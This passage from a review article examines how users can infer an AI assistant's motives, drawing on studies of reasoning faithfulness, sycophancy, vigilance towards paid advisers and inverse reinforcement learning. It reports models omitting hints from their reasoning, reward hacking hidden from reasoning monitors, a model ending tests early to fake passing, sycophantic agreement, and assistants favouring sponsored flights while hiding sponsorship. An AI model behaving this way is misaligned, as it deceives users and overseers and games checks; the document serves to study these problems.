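Users can therefore learn something about an AI system's ability from its visible reasoning. This reasoning also seems to be the most promising cue to the system's motives, because if a commission influenced its choice of flight, the commission might appear in the reasoning. But the model generates the reasoning too, and may leave out what actually produced the answer.

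Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning acknowledged hints about the answer that researchers had slipped into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden influence affected a model's answer. If an influenced model fails to mention the influence three times in four, and an uninfluenced model never mentions one, then an answer that mentions no influence should lower her estimate only to 43%, or 0.75/(0.75 + 1).

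Training can make silence even less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut that the trainers did not intend, such as tampering with a test instead of writing code that passes it. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the training rewards either change.

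During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less. Under the same assumptions as above, a user who suspected a shortcut with 50% probability, then saw none mentioned, would have lowered that probability to 10% at the start of the run but only to 27% at the end.

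The run was not part of any production model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is chain of thought, the written reasoning) says that Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once. It also says that such accidents could lead people to mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an innocent error.

Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile for those who can see all of it. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that ended tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. But products such as ChatGPT and Gemini show ordinary users only an abbreviated version. If that version gives the sponsor's name as a reason for choosing a flight, the traveller has strong evidence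 of bias, but its absence should reassure her very little. The tests above used hints and shortcuts, so models may leave commissions unmentioned more or less often than those tests suggest.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is one bias that users encounter directly, as agreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, set up four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, the "soft" sycophantic version to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the "hard" sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of the facts. The baseline version got no such instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on general-knowledge questions with no pressure from a user. The table shows their results on sycophancy tests, in per cent.

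| | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right answer after a user repeatedly challenged it | 82 | 60 | 45 | 9 |
| Accepted the user's assumptions without question | 20 | 50 | 59 | 72 |
| Sided with both parties to the same quarrel, each time hearing one side | 19 | 25 | 41 | 63 |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already agreeable.

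Participants changed their opinions at similar rates with all four versions. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% of those with the baseline, but the overall difference between versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not detectably differ between versions.

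Participants trusted the baseline assistant more than the objective version, although the baseline gave up correct answers far more readily. They were discussing matters of opinion and could not have learned this from their conversations, so the result does not show that people knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone along with its tendency to agree, so participants may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

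Agreement may also make people less suspicious. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and others had no adviser. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

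On seven-point scales, participants rated the AI advisers higher than the human ones for both trustworthiness (5.64 against 4.35) and sycophancy (5.68 against 4.81). The sycophancy ratings were consistent with the chat logs, in which 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was planning to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. With both kinds of adviser, participants who found their adviser more sycophantic tended to find it less manipulative (correlations of about −0.4).

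Agreement was probably not the main reason the AI earned more trust than the human advisers. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while human advisers wrote 65, and it gave facts and reasons more often. Among people who talked to the AI, ratings of its trustworthiness correlated at 0.76 with ratings of the advice's quality but only 0.22 with ratings of sycophancy. The trustworthiness score also averaged ratings of four statements, only one of which was about motive (whether the adviser was loyal and had the participant's best interests at heart). A participant who found the AI competent but had no idea whom it served could therefore still have given it a good score.

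Greater trust did not lead to different decisions. Average donations were £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The evidence that advice made no difference is weak to moderate, so a small effect remains possible.

Maier and colleagues also asked the model to make the donation decision itself, without a participant, and it gave all £97 to the charity in 20 out of 20 trials. In conversations with participants, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 average for human advisers. The researchers attribute the change to the model accommodating the participant's point of view. A participant who heard a figure close to her own could easily have mistaken it for independent support.

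### What people hear beforehand

Somebody can also tell users what a system's motives are. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) tested the effect of this in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health support chatbot for about half an hour. Half used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. Beforehand, the researchers told each participant that the chatbot cared about their well-being, had no motives, or had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them.

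Among people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% came to believe it, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was malicious. People in the caring group also rated the chatbot's mental health advice as more effective, although every group used the same chatbots. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, suggested that a warning leads people to form their own opinion instead of adopting the one they are given.

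These conversations were poor evidence of the chatbot's motives. People who thought it was caring wrote to it more positively and got more positive replies, while suspicious people wrote more negatively and got more negative replies. The gap widened as the conversation went on, so a user who tested her first impression by talking to the chatbot would have tended to confirm it. The effect was stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. Current models are far more responsive than either, but that doesn't show that the effect has grown.

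The trust that these descriptions produced was what Jacovi and colleagues call unwarranted, because it didn't depend on anything about the system. Later experiments gave people true information, but about ability. Ventura and colleagues compared five introductions to their skin-lesion system. Only one reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance. That introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction for the same lesion. Chen and colleagues' participants agreed with the AI 11 points less often once they had the personality score and knew that the AI lacked it. The drop was only about 9 points for those who also saw the AI's reasoning. So a specific, true statement about a system's limits can usefully affect trust, though other cues can partly offset the effect.

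### Cues to what a system is optimised for

Users can learn something about an assistant's motives from its agreement, as long as they don't mistake agreement for goodwill. Training on approval produces agreement, so an assistant that accepts a claim the user knows is false may well be optimised for her approval. She could test this by asking a question she knows the answer to, then insisting on a wrong answer.

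Naveed and Fain's figures give a rough estimate of how much she would learn. Suppose she thinks an assistant is equally likely to resemble their objective version or their hard sycophantic one. If it ends up with the right answer despite her objections, the odds become 82 to 9 in favour of the objective version, or about 90%. She would find it much harder to distinguish the objective version from an ordinary, fairly agreeable assistant. The odds would then be 82 to 60, or 58%, so she would need to repeat the test with several questions. The figures come from one small model under particular instructions, so real assistants may be easier or harder to tell apart.

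This test would not expose a commission. An assistant that recommends the sponsored airline can still stand firm when challenged about the capital of Australia, and the traveller may trust its recommendation more as a result. She could learn about the commission only from the model's visible reasoning, where it may not appear, or from someone who knows about it and may well be earning it.

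## How people judge advice from someone with a stake in it

Suppose the traveller does find out that the booking site earns a commission on the flight its assistant recommended. The recommendation is now weaker evidence that the flight suits her, but it may still be useful, so she has to decide how much weight to give it. People face the same problem with estate agents, doctors who take money from drug companies, and friends who get a bonus for each person they sign up to a credit card. Psychologists have studied how people handle this problem, mostly with human advisers.

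Vigilance means adjusting how much one believes a source according to its competence and motives. Dan Sperber and colleagues made that distinction in a 2010 review. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) says that later research has dealt mainly with competence, but cites earlier work suggesting that people also react to motives. For example, people find research less credible when they learn it was privately funded. People who learned of a scientist's links to a lobby also interpreted misleading evidence from that scientist more accurately, so knowing a source's motive can improve judgement as well as lower trust.

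### A model of an adviser with mixed motives

Oktar and colleagues asked how a perfectly rational listener would treat advice from someone with a stake in it. They built on the Rational Speech Acts framework, which models a listener who interprets a remark by asking why the speaker chose it over the alternatives. Earlier versions assumed the speaker was either entirely cooperative or entirely out to deceive. Oktar and colleagues also allowed for mixed motives, such as those of a friend who wants to help but would also like to earn a bonus. A later preprint, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, describes the model in three steps.

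The adviser first weighs the listener's interests against his own. If she takes action $a$, she gets a reward $R_L(a)$ and he gets a reward $R_S(a)$ ($L$ is for listener and $S$ for speaker). He cares about a mixture of the two:

$$R_{\text{Joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

The number $\lambda$ measures his benevolence. At 1 he cares only about her, and at 0 only about himself.

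He then chooses what to say. The probability that he makes a particular remark $u$ is

$$P_S(u \mid R_S, R_L, \lambda) \propto \exp\Big\{\beta_S \sum_a R_{\text{Joint}}(a)\,\pi_{L_0}(a \mid u)\Big\}$$

Here $\pi_{L_0}(a \mid u)$ is the chance that a naive listener, who takes advice at face value, will take action $a$ after hearing $u$. The sum is the reward the adviser can expect from saying $u$. The parameter $\beta_S$ measures how strongly the adviser prefers more rewarding remarks, so at 0 he would choose remarks at random. The sign $\propto$ means the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

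Finally, a vigilant listener, $L_1$, reasons backwards from the remark to her own reward:

$$P_{L_1}(R_L \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid R_S, R_L, \lambda)\,P(R_S)\,P(R_L)\,P(\lambda)$$

The last three terms are her beliefs, before he gave the advice, about his reward, her reward and his benevolence. For each reward she might get, she asks how likely he would have been to give this advice. If she is unsure what he earns or how much he cares about her, she averages over the possibilities.

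The numbers in this example are invented. The traveller is choosing between two flights, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 0, and before she hears any advice each is equally likely to be the better one. Her adviser knows which is better, expects her to do what he says, and has a $\beta_S$ of 4. An airline may have offered him a payment, worth 1 to him, if she takes the first flight.

Suppose the adviser is fairly selfish, with a $\lambda$ of 0.3, and will get the payment if he recommends the first flight. If the first flight is better, recommending it brings a joint reward of 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 and recommending the second brings nothing, so he recommends the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%. If the second flight is better, recommending the first brings 0.7 and recommending the second brings 0.3, so he recommends the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.6})$, or 83%. She would hear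 much the same advice in both cases, so a recommendation of the first flight should raise her belief that it is better only from 50% to 98/(98 + 83), or 54%. Without a payment, he would recommend the first flight 77% of the time when it was better and 23% of the time when it was not, so the same recommendation would raise her belief to 77%.

The table gives her belief, in per cent, that the flight he recommends is the better one.

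| | No payment | Payment for the recommended flight | Payment for the other flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly selfish adviser ($\lambda$ = 0.3) | 77 | 54 | 90 |
| Benevolent adviser ($\lambda$ = 0.8) | 96 | 92 | 98 |

When an adviser is paid to recommend a flight, the payment is a second possible reason for the recommendation, so the recommendation is weaker evidence that the flight is good. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The payment matters much less if the adviser is benevolent, because a benevolent adviser would seldom recommend the worse flight for money. Advice against the adviser's own interest is especially convincing, so a selfish adviser is more believable when he passes up a payment than when nobody offered him one.

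Two travellers who disagree about $\lambda$ will draw different conclusions from the same paid recommendation, leaving one 92% sure and the other 54%. The preprint suggests that this may contribute to political polarisation if partisans assume that informants on the other side are selfish.

The model assumes that the adviser always knows what is best for the listener, so it leaves out competence. It also assumes that he chooses his words for someone who will take them at face value, whereas an experienced salesman expects suspicion and may criticise a minor feature of the product to seem honest.

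### Two tests with human advisers

After a first study with 77 people, the researchers ran two larger experiments, described in the preprint. In the first of these, 626 participants in the United States each considered advice about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to receive a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants saw all 16 combinations and, for each, rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. Afterwards they rated how much each adviser cared about them and how good each bonus would be for the adviser, and the researchers used these ratings as $\lambda$ and $R_S$ in the model.

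People believed the advice more when they thought the adviser cared about them, and less when the adviser stood to gain more. As in the worked example, the gain mattered less when they thought the adviser cared. Average ratings for the 16 combinations correlated with the model's predictions at .96 for credit cards, .94 for houses and .99 for prescriptions.

Individual ratings were much less orderly than average ratings, and the model accounted for only about 32% of their variation. A much simpler rule, $\lambda - R_S$, which subtracts the adviser's payment from his benevolence, accounted for about as much. That rule has no adjustable parameters, while the model has three. The model did better only at predicting how much an adviser's benevolence reduces the effect of a bigger bonus.

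For the second experiment, the researchers needed a situation in which a bigger payment to the adviser was good news for the listener. Its 555 participants read one of three stories:

- The adviser and the new cardholder would split the referral bonus equally.
- Houses with high commissions were ones whose owners had to sell quickly, at a steep discount.
- Drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients.

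The simple rule still subtracts the payment in these cases. The model can represent the link between the two rewards with a number $\rho$. When the link is positive, a payment of size $x$ (from 0 to 1) means that the option is good for the listener with probability

$$P(R_L = 1 \mid R_S = x) = (1-\rho)\times 0.5 + \rho x$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, a payment of 1 raises that chance from 50% to 75% before any recommendation, and a payment of 0 lowers it to 25%. With the fairly selfish adviser above, the traveller would then be 53% sure of the recommended flight if the adviser got no payment for it and 78% sure if he did.

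Participants' ratings rose with the adviser's gain, as the model predicted. The average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at .96 for each kind of advice. Their correlations with the simple rule were −.59 for cards, −.21 for houses and −.49 for prescriptions, though only the correlation for cards is clearly different from zero. A rule that added the payment would have predicted these ratings well, but it would have failed to predict those in the first experiment.

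The preprint describes this result as incentives increasing trust, but participants may not have trusted the adviser any more than before. Half of a $1,000 bonus makes a card a better choice, and a steep discount makes a house a better deal, whether or not anyone recommends them. The researchers also explained to participants how the rewards were linked, and excluded 83 people who did not understand. The experiment does show that people don't automatically think worse of an option because somebody earns money from it.

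The adviser's and listener's rewards can also be negatively related. In the 77-person study, some ratings of the stranger's card fell below the neutral point, as if his recommendation counted against it, whereas in the basic model a selfish adviser's recommendation is at worst uninformative. Participants may have assumed that companies pay bonuses to offload poor cards. With a $\rho$ of −0.5, the traveller's belief in the selfish adviser's paid recommendation would drop to 28%. She would have a similar reason for suspicion if the site's commission were a percentage of the fare, because the site would earn the most from the most expensive flights.

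Participants in all these experiments read exactly what the adviser would earn, which a traveller seldom knows. They were also imagining a decision with no right answer, so the researchers could check whether participants' vigilance matched the model, but not whether it would have saved the participants money.

Some evidence comes from people who actually advised each other. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of people answer the same questions online, one after the other. A competitive incentive made dishonest advice more common and reduced the advice's influence.

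### Learning an adviser's motives from experience

People can sometimes work out an adviser's intentions from how his advice turns out, even when nobody tells them what he earns. In a study published in 2014, 16 pairs of volunteers played an economic game as player and adviser. The player bet on a lottery using a pie chart and the adviser's recommendation. The adviser had better information than the player, and his incentives changed during the game, so he sometimes gained by helping the player and sometimes by misleading him.

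The players' choices best fitted a model in which they tracked both how accurate the adviser's advice was and how changeable his intentions were. They were more likely to act on their estimate of his accuracy when they thought his intentions were currently stable. The model's estimates also predicted how helpful the players said their advisers had been and what the advisers said about their own strategies.

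Each lottery in the game had an outcome, so the players could learn from their results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much such feedback matters when the adviser is an AI system. Their participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to test how much this record affected the model's influence.

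When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they trusted the consistently right model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. They tended to start with high trust and lose it only after seeing evidence of mistakes. A good record could also mislead them, since a model that had been right four times could still persuade them of a wrong answer on the fifth question.

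These participants may not have been judging the model's motives. In another experiment, a helpful record also made a bare hint ("The correct answer is A") more persuasive, and the benefit was not significantly greater for a conversation. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people may have learned how reliable a cue was. Learning this would be enough to reject an adviser who is always wrong, but it would be less useful against one who is wrong only when he stands to make money, because his overall record could look good.

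An adviser who misleads people without saying anything false is even harder to catch. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) studied this in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, using a game in which people guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues. If the clues are points inside the rectangle, a helpful provider can mark two opposite corners. A misleading one can mark two points close together, which is truthful but suggests a much smaller rectangle. The clues came from a helpful provider, a provider who picked clues at random, or one of two providers who could mislead but not lie.

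People learned from the helpful provider nearly as efficiently as a Bayesian model would, even when nobody had described the provider to them beforehand. They usually recognised when a provider was unhelpful, but had trouble identifying a misleading strategy and responding to it. Without explicit feedback, they assumed the provider meant to help, and even with feedback they adjusted less than the Bayesian model did. They also often treated random clues as helpful, especially if they had been providers themselves.

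Listeners can, in principle, correct for a speaker's motives. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) simulated listeners who hear only selective truths, as when a researcher funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Credulous listeners, who assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners came closer to the truth even when the speaker only wanted to persuade them, but took longer.

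The vigilant listener does this by considering what else the speaker could have said. If most patients had improved, a researcher who wanted to promote the drug would have said "most", so "some" suggests that most did not. A traveller could reason the same way about an assistant that praises a flight's legroom and free baggage but never calls it the cheapest. She would also need to know which flight the assistant was trying to sell and what it could truthfully have said about the price. Fang and colleagues' listeners were computer models, and the participants in the rectangle game struggled with an easier version of the task.

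### Whether vigilance carries over to AI

The traveller can allow for a motive only if she thinks of it. This idea is central to the Persuasion Knowledge Model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. As Tannenbaum summarises it, the model distinguishes people's beliefs about an attempt to influence them from the claims in the message. In 2000 Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found that people scrutinise a salesperson more when a commercial motive comes readily to mind. Participants in the credit card experiment didn't have to think of the motive themselves, because the bonus was printed next to the recommendation.

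People seem less likely to think of commercial motives when the seller is an AI system. *Something Smells Fishy* (Hwang, Lee and Yoon, 2025) reports five experiments in which people found messages from AI sales assistants more credible than messages from human ones when the attempt to persuade was obvious. People were less suspicious of the AI assistants because they thought them less likely to have hidden motives. The difference shrank when the AI assistant came with information about a particular company, which led people to think about what the company wanted.

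MSI's *Can Robots Persuade People to Buy Products?*, a research summary for marketers, says that people do not perceive autonomous goals or intentions in artificial agents. In terms of Oktar and colleagues' model, people appear to estimate the seller's reward, $R_S$, as close to zero because they are thinking about the machine and not its owner.

If so, telling people about the owner's profit should make them more careful, and there is some evidence that it does. Tannenbaum reports that Matthew Farmer and R. Dustin Harding found in *Artificial persuasion* (2026) that explicit signs of a profit motive can make people less willing to pay for products recommended by an AI system than for those recommended by a human. He gives the direction of the effect but not its size. He also cites a 2023 paper by Adelle Yang, Yu Gu and Sijin Chen on the commercial penalty for AI sellers that people see as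 pursuing profit single-mindedly. This suggests that a profit motive might count against an AI seller more than a human one. People can believe that a human agent on commission still cares about them, but they may assume that a program designed to make money has a $\lambda$ of zero.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found no such effect when people talked to the AI system before choosing. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Whatever the market did, the first was better for purchases of up to 66 units and the second for larger ones. Participants had already set the amount they would invest when they saw the fees, so each had one right answer, though it was not obvious.

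Some investors then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. One group knew the chatbot only as an AI adviser. Another group knew it as their bank's chatbot, and knew that a participant standing in for the bank would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. A third group talked to a human adviser who they knew would earn a bonus in the same way. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund. Without any advice, 64% did.

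| Source of advice | When it promoted the worse fund | When it promoted the better fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no bank mentioned | 34 | 87 |
| Bank's chatbot | 35 | 90 |
| Human adviser on commission | 49 | 80 |

Greubel and colleagues expected the bank's interest to make investors more sceptical, but they detected no effect. Each figure was based on about 300 investors, so they could have missed an effect of several percentage points.

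Investors did not know how large the bonus was or which fund would earn it, so they could not have known which way to correct for it. They still had a reason to rely less on the advice. If the fairly selfish adviser in the flight example were equally likely to be earning money from either flight, the traveller's confidence in his recommendation should fall from 77% to 57%, compared with a fall from 96% to 95% for the benevolent adviser. The investors may therefore have thought that the chatbot meant well despite the bank's interest, or they may never have connected the bonus with the chatbot's arguments.

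Investors resisted the human advisers more than the chatbots, which could mean that they were more vigilant towards people. But the experiment had no unpaid human advisers, and the chatbots may have argued better. Greubel and colleagues had a language model rate how persuasive each conversation was, and the ratings accounted for a considerable share of the gap between AI and human advice. The gap was smaller, but didn't disappear, when a smaller group of investors talked to people who said they worked as financial advisers.

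Vigilance learned from human advisers may also lead people to expect the wrong kind of bias. An assistant's reward may depend on the user's approval rather than a commission, as in models of a user who suspects a chatbot of sycophancy. Even an ordinary commission may not affect an AI system as it would affect a person. The equation that Wu and colleagues fitted to their data on sponsored flights has nearly the same form as the adviser's choice between two options in Oktar and colleagues' model. In Wu and colleagues' equation, one term represents what the customer saves, like $\lambda R_L$, and another represents what the company earns, like $(1-\lambda)R_S$.

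Participants in the credit card experiment sensibly worried less about a friend with a $10 bonus than about one with a $1,000 bonus. A small commission is less reassuring when the adviser is one of Wu and colleagues' models, because most of them did not respond consistently to the commission's size.

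## Working out a system's objective from its behaviour

The advisers' incentives were visible in the credit card experiment, but most assistants' incentives are not, so a traveller who wants to know whose interests an assistant serves may have to infer this from its recommendations.

People routinely infer each other's goals from behaviour. If a colleague walks past the nearest café every morning to reach another one, she probably prefers the coffee there. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes such everyday guesses about goals as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns which actions maximise it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed actions and looks for a reward function that they maximise. Engineers usually use the inverse method to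 let a robot learn what people want by watching them, but the same mathematics can describe a person inferring a machine's objective from its behaviour.

### Why different objectives fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main difficulty, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose a system takes the same action, $a_1$, in every state it can be in. They proved that a reward function $R$, which gives each state a reward, makes this behaviour optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

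$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0$$

Here $P_a$ is a table of the chances that action $a$ leads from one state to another, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the total reward the system can expect from each state if it keeps taking $a_1$. The inequality means that taking a different action once, in any state, would not increase that total.

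A reward of zero everywhere fits any observed behaviour, because a system with nothing to gain has no reason to act differently. Doubling any reward function that fits also gives another that fits. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing, from the functions that fit, one that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This produces a single answer, but doesn't guarantee that it is the system's real objective.

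The same problem arises with a single choice of flight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant recommends a sponsored flight at €400 over an equivalent one at €210. The site earns a 10% commission, or €40, on the sponsored flight and nothing on the other. The assistant might score each flight as

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{commission} - \text{fare}$$

It would then prefer the sponsored flight only if $40w - 400$ is at least $-210$, so $w$ must be at least 4.75. The traveller could conclude that the assistant values a euro for the site at least 4.75 times as much as a euro for her, but she couldn't tell whether the true figure is five or fifty. If the sponsored flight had been cheaper, any $w$ from zero upwards would have fitted, and she would have learned nothing about the assistant's priorities.

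The assistant might instead ignore the size of the commission and add a fixed bonus to any sponsored flight. A bonus of €200 would lead to the same recommendation as a $w$ of 5. But if the commission fell to 1%, an assistant with a $w$ of 5 would switch to the cheaper flight, while one with the fixed bonus would still recommend the sponsored flight. Most of the models Wu and colleagues tested behaved more like the assistant with the fixed bonus. A traveller could therefore identify the sponsor correctly and still predict the bias wrongly.

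More varied observations can rule out some of the candidate objectives. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies agents that care partly about their own rewards and partly about other agents' rewards, much like the adviser with mixed motives. An observer must see the agents in several different groups to work out each agent's own rewards, even if the observer already knows how altruistic each agent is. If the observer sees them in several groups, not knowing how altruistic they are adds no further ambiguity. The equivalent for a travel assistant would be to watch it serve different travellers under different sponsors, but a traveller using one booking site sees only her own case.

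### What a sponsored recommendation reveals

Most people don't need to know an assistant's exact reward function. The traveller may only want to know whether her assistant is sponsor-driven or neutral, and she can reason backwards from its recommendations, as the vigilant listener does from advice.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a sponsor-driven assistant recommends the sponsored flight in 80% of cases where the sponsor's interests conflict with the traveller's. A neutral assistant does so in 10% of those cases, by mistake. The traveller initially thinks there is a 10% chance that her assistant is sponsor-driven. If she sees it recommend the sponsored flight in a conflict, she should raise her estimate to $0.1 \times 0.8 / (0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1)$, or 47%. A second such recommendation should raise it to 88%.

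When the sponsored flight is also the best one for the user, a sponsor-driven assistant and a neutral one will both usually recommend it. If, for example, the sponsor-driven assistant does so 98% of the time and the neutral one 90%, the user learns almost nothing from the recommendation about which kind of assistant she is using.

In practice she seldom knows whether a case is a conflict, because she would need to know which airlines pay commission and which flight would suit her best. Suppose she knows who the sponsors are and thinks that half of the cases are conflicts. The sponsor-driven assistant would then recommend a sponsored flight 89% of the time overall, and the neutral assistant would do so 50% of the time. The table shows her suspicion, as a percentage, after each recommendation of a sponsored flight.

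| What she knows | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|
| It was a conflict | 47 | 88 |
| The sponsored flight was also best for her | 11 | 12 |
| Half of such cases are conflicts, but not which | 17 | 26 |

If she couldn't tell which cases were conflicts, she would need seven sponsored recommendations in a row to become about as suspicious (86%) as two known conflicts would make her. This assumes she can recognise a sponsored flight, but the models Wu and colleagues tested often concealed the sponsorship.

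A milder bias is harder to spot. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight in 28% of conflicts. If a sponsor-driven assistant did so at the same rate, two such recommendations in known conflicts would raise the traveller's suspicion only to 47%. Her initial suspicion matters too. People seem to suspect AI sellers of hidden motives less than human ones, and a traveller who began with a suspicion of 1% would reach only 39% after two such recommendations, even if the sponsor-driven assistant favoured the sponsored flight in 80% of conflicts.

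The calculation also covers only two possibilities. When the sponsor is a large airline, an assistant that favours large airlines because they appear often in its training text would recommend the same flights as one earning a commission. The traveller could then become very confident that the assistant was earning a commission when it was not.

### Teaching people a robot's objective

Roboticists have studied how a machine could make its objective easier to infer. Their experiments use simulated cars and simple games, and none of the machines has a commercial objective. This engineering research is a starting point for studying the traveller's problem, and it shows how well people can infer a machine's objective when its designers are trying to help.

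Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, wanted passengers to be able to predict what a self-driving car would do in traffic they hadn't seen it handle. Their simulated car weighed factors such as distance from other cars, acceleration and progress towards its goal. A cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike on an empty road, where safety and speed don't conflict, so watching them there doesn't reveal how they weigh the two. The difference shows when the car has to merge and another car is in the way. Similarly, recommending a flight that suits both the traveller and the sponsor doesn't reveal whose interests a system favours.

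Huang and colleagues had a program choose the most informative scenes from 21,216 possible ones, which required a model of how people learn. A perfect observer could eliminate every objective under which the car's path was even slightly less than optimal, and the program needed to show such an observer only one scene. Real people can't judge paths so finely, so the researchers tried several models of an approximate observer, who still considers an objective possible if the path it would produce is close enough to the one the car took.

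In the main experiment, 191 people recruited online watched scenes chosen with one of these models. They then predicted which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations and rated their confidence. The best approximate model kept or eliminated objectives according to the physical distance between paths. People taught with it did significantly better than those who saw the single scene chosen for a perfect observer. The number of scenes people saw barely correlated with their scores (0.03).

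The advantage of chosen scenes over random ones was less clear. Another 33 people watched eight random scenes, and their scores were not significantly lower than those of people taught with the best model (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues found that one-sided examples misled people. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front, and they did worse on merging than people who had seen neither. The researchers then made the program show both ways of handling each kind of situation and tested it on 63 more people. The improved program did better than random scenes, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

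One-sided experience could mislead a traveller in the same way. If she has used an assistant only on routes where no sponsor competes, she has seen only honest recommendations and may expect the same on a route where a sponsor does compete.

The designers could also tell the traveller the objective directly. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish explanations that describe a reward function's factors and weights from those that demonstrate the behaviour it produces. A booking site could tell the traveller that its assistant values a euro of commission as much as five euros of her money, or it could show her a dozen of its recommendations. Sanneman and Shah predict that describing the weights will work better for simple reward functions and demonstrations for complex ones. They also expect people to understand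 less of either kind of explanation while doing another task. They propose an experiment to test these predictions but report no results. They mainly want to help people see what a robot has misunderstood so that they can correct it.

They proposed four ways to measure understanding:

- People describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions.
- They select the factors it uses from a list and assign weights to them.
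- They choose which of several courses of action is best by the robot's standards.
- They demonstrate what they think the robot should do, and lose points according to how much reward their version misses.

Asking people to describe the robot's decisions and weight its factors tests whether they know its objective, while asking them to choose and demonstrate actions tests whether they can predict what follows from that objective. Sanneman and Shah warn that someone who understands every factor and weight may still be unable to turn them into a plan.

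Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, tried to make the AI's behaviour easier to interpret. Nearly 1,000 people took part in their experiments, which used a game on an eight-by-eight grid. A person and an AI agent each move towards one of two goals and score only if both reach the same type of goal. They can't communicate, so each has to infer the other's goal from its moves.

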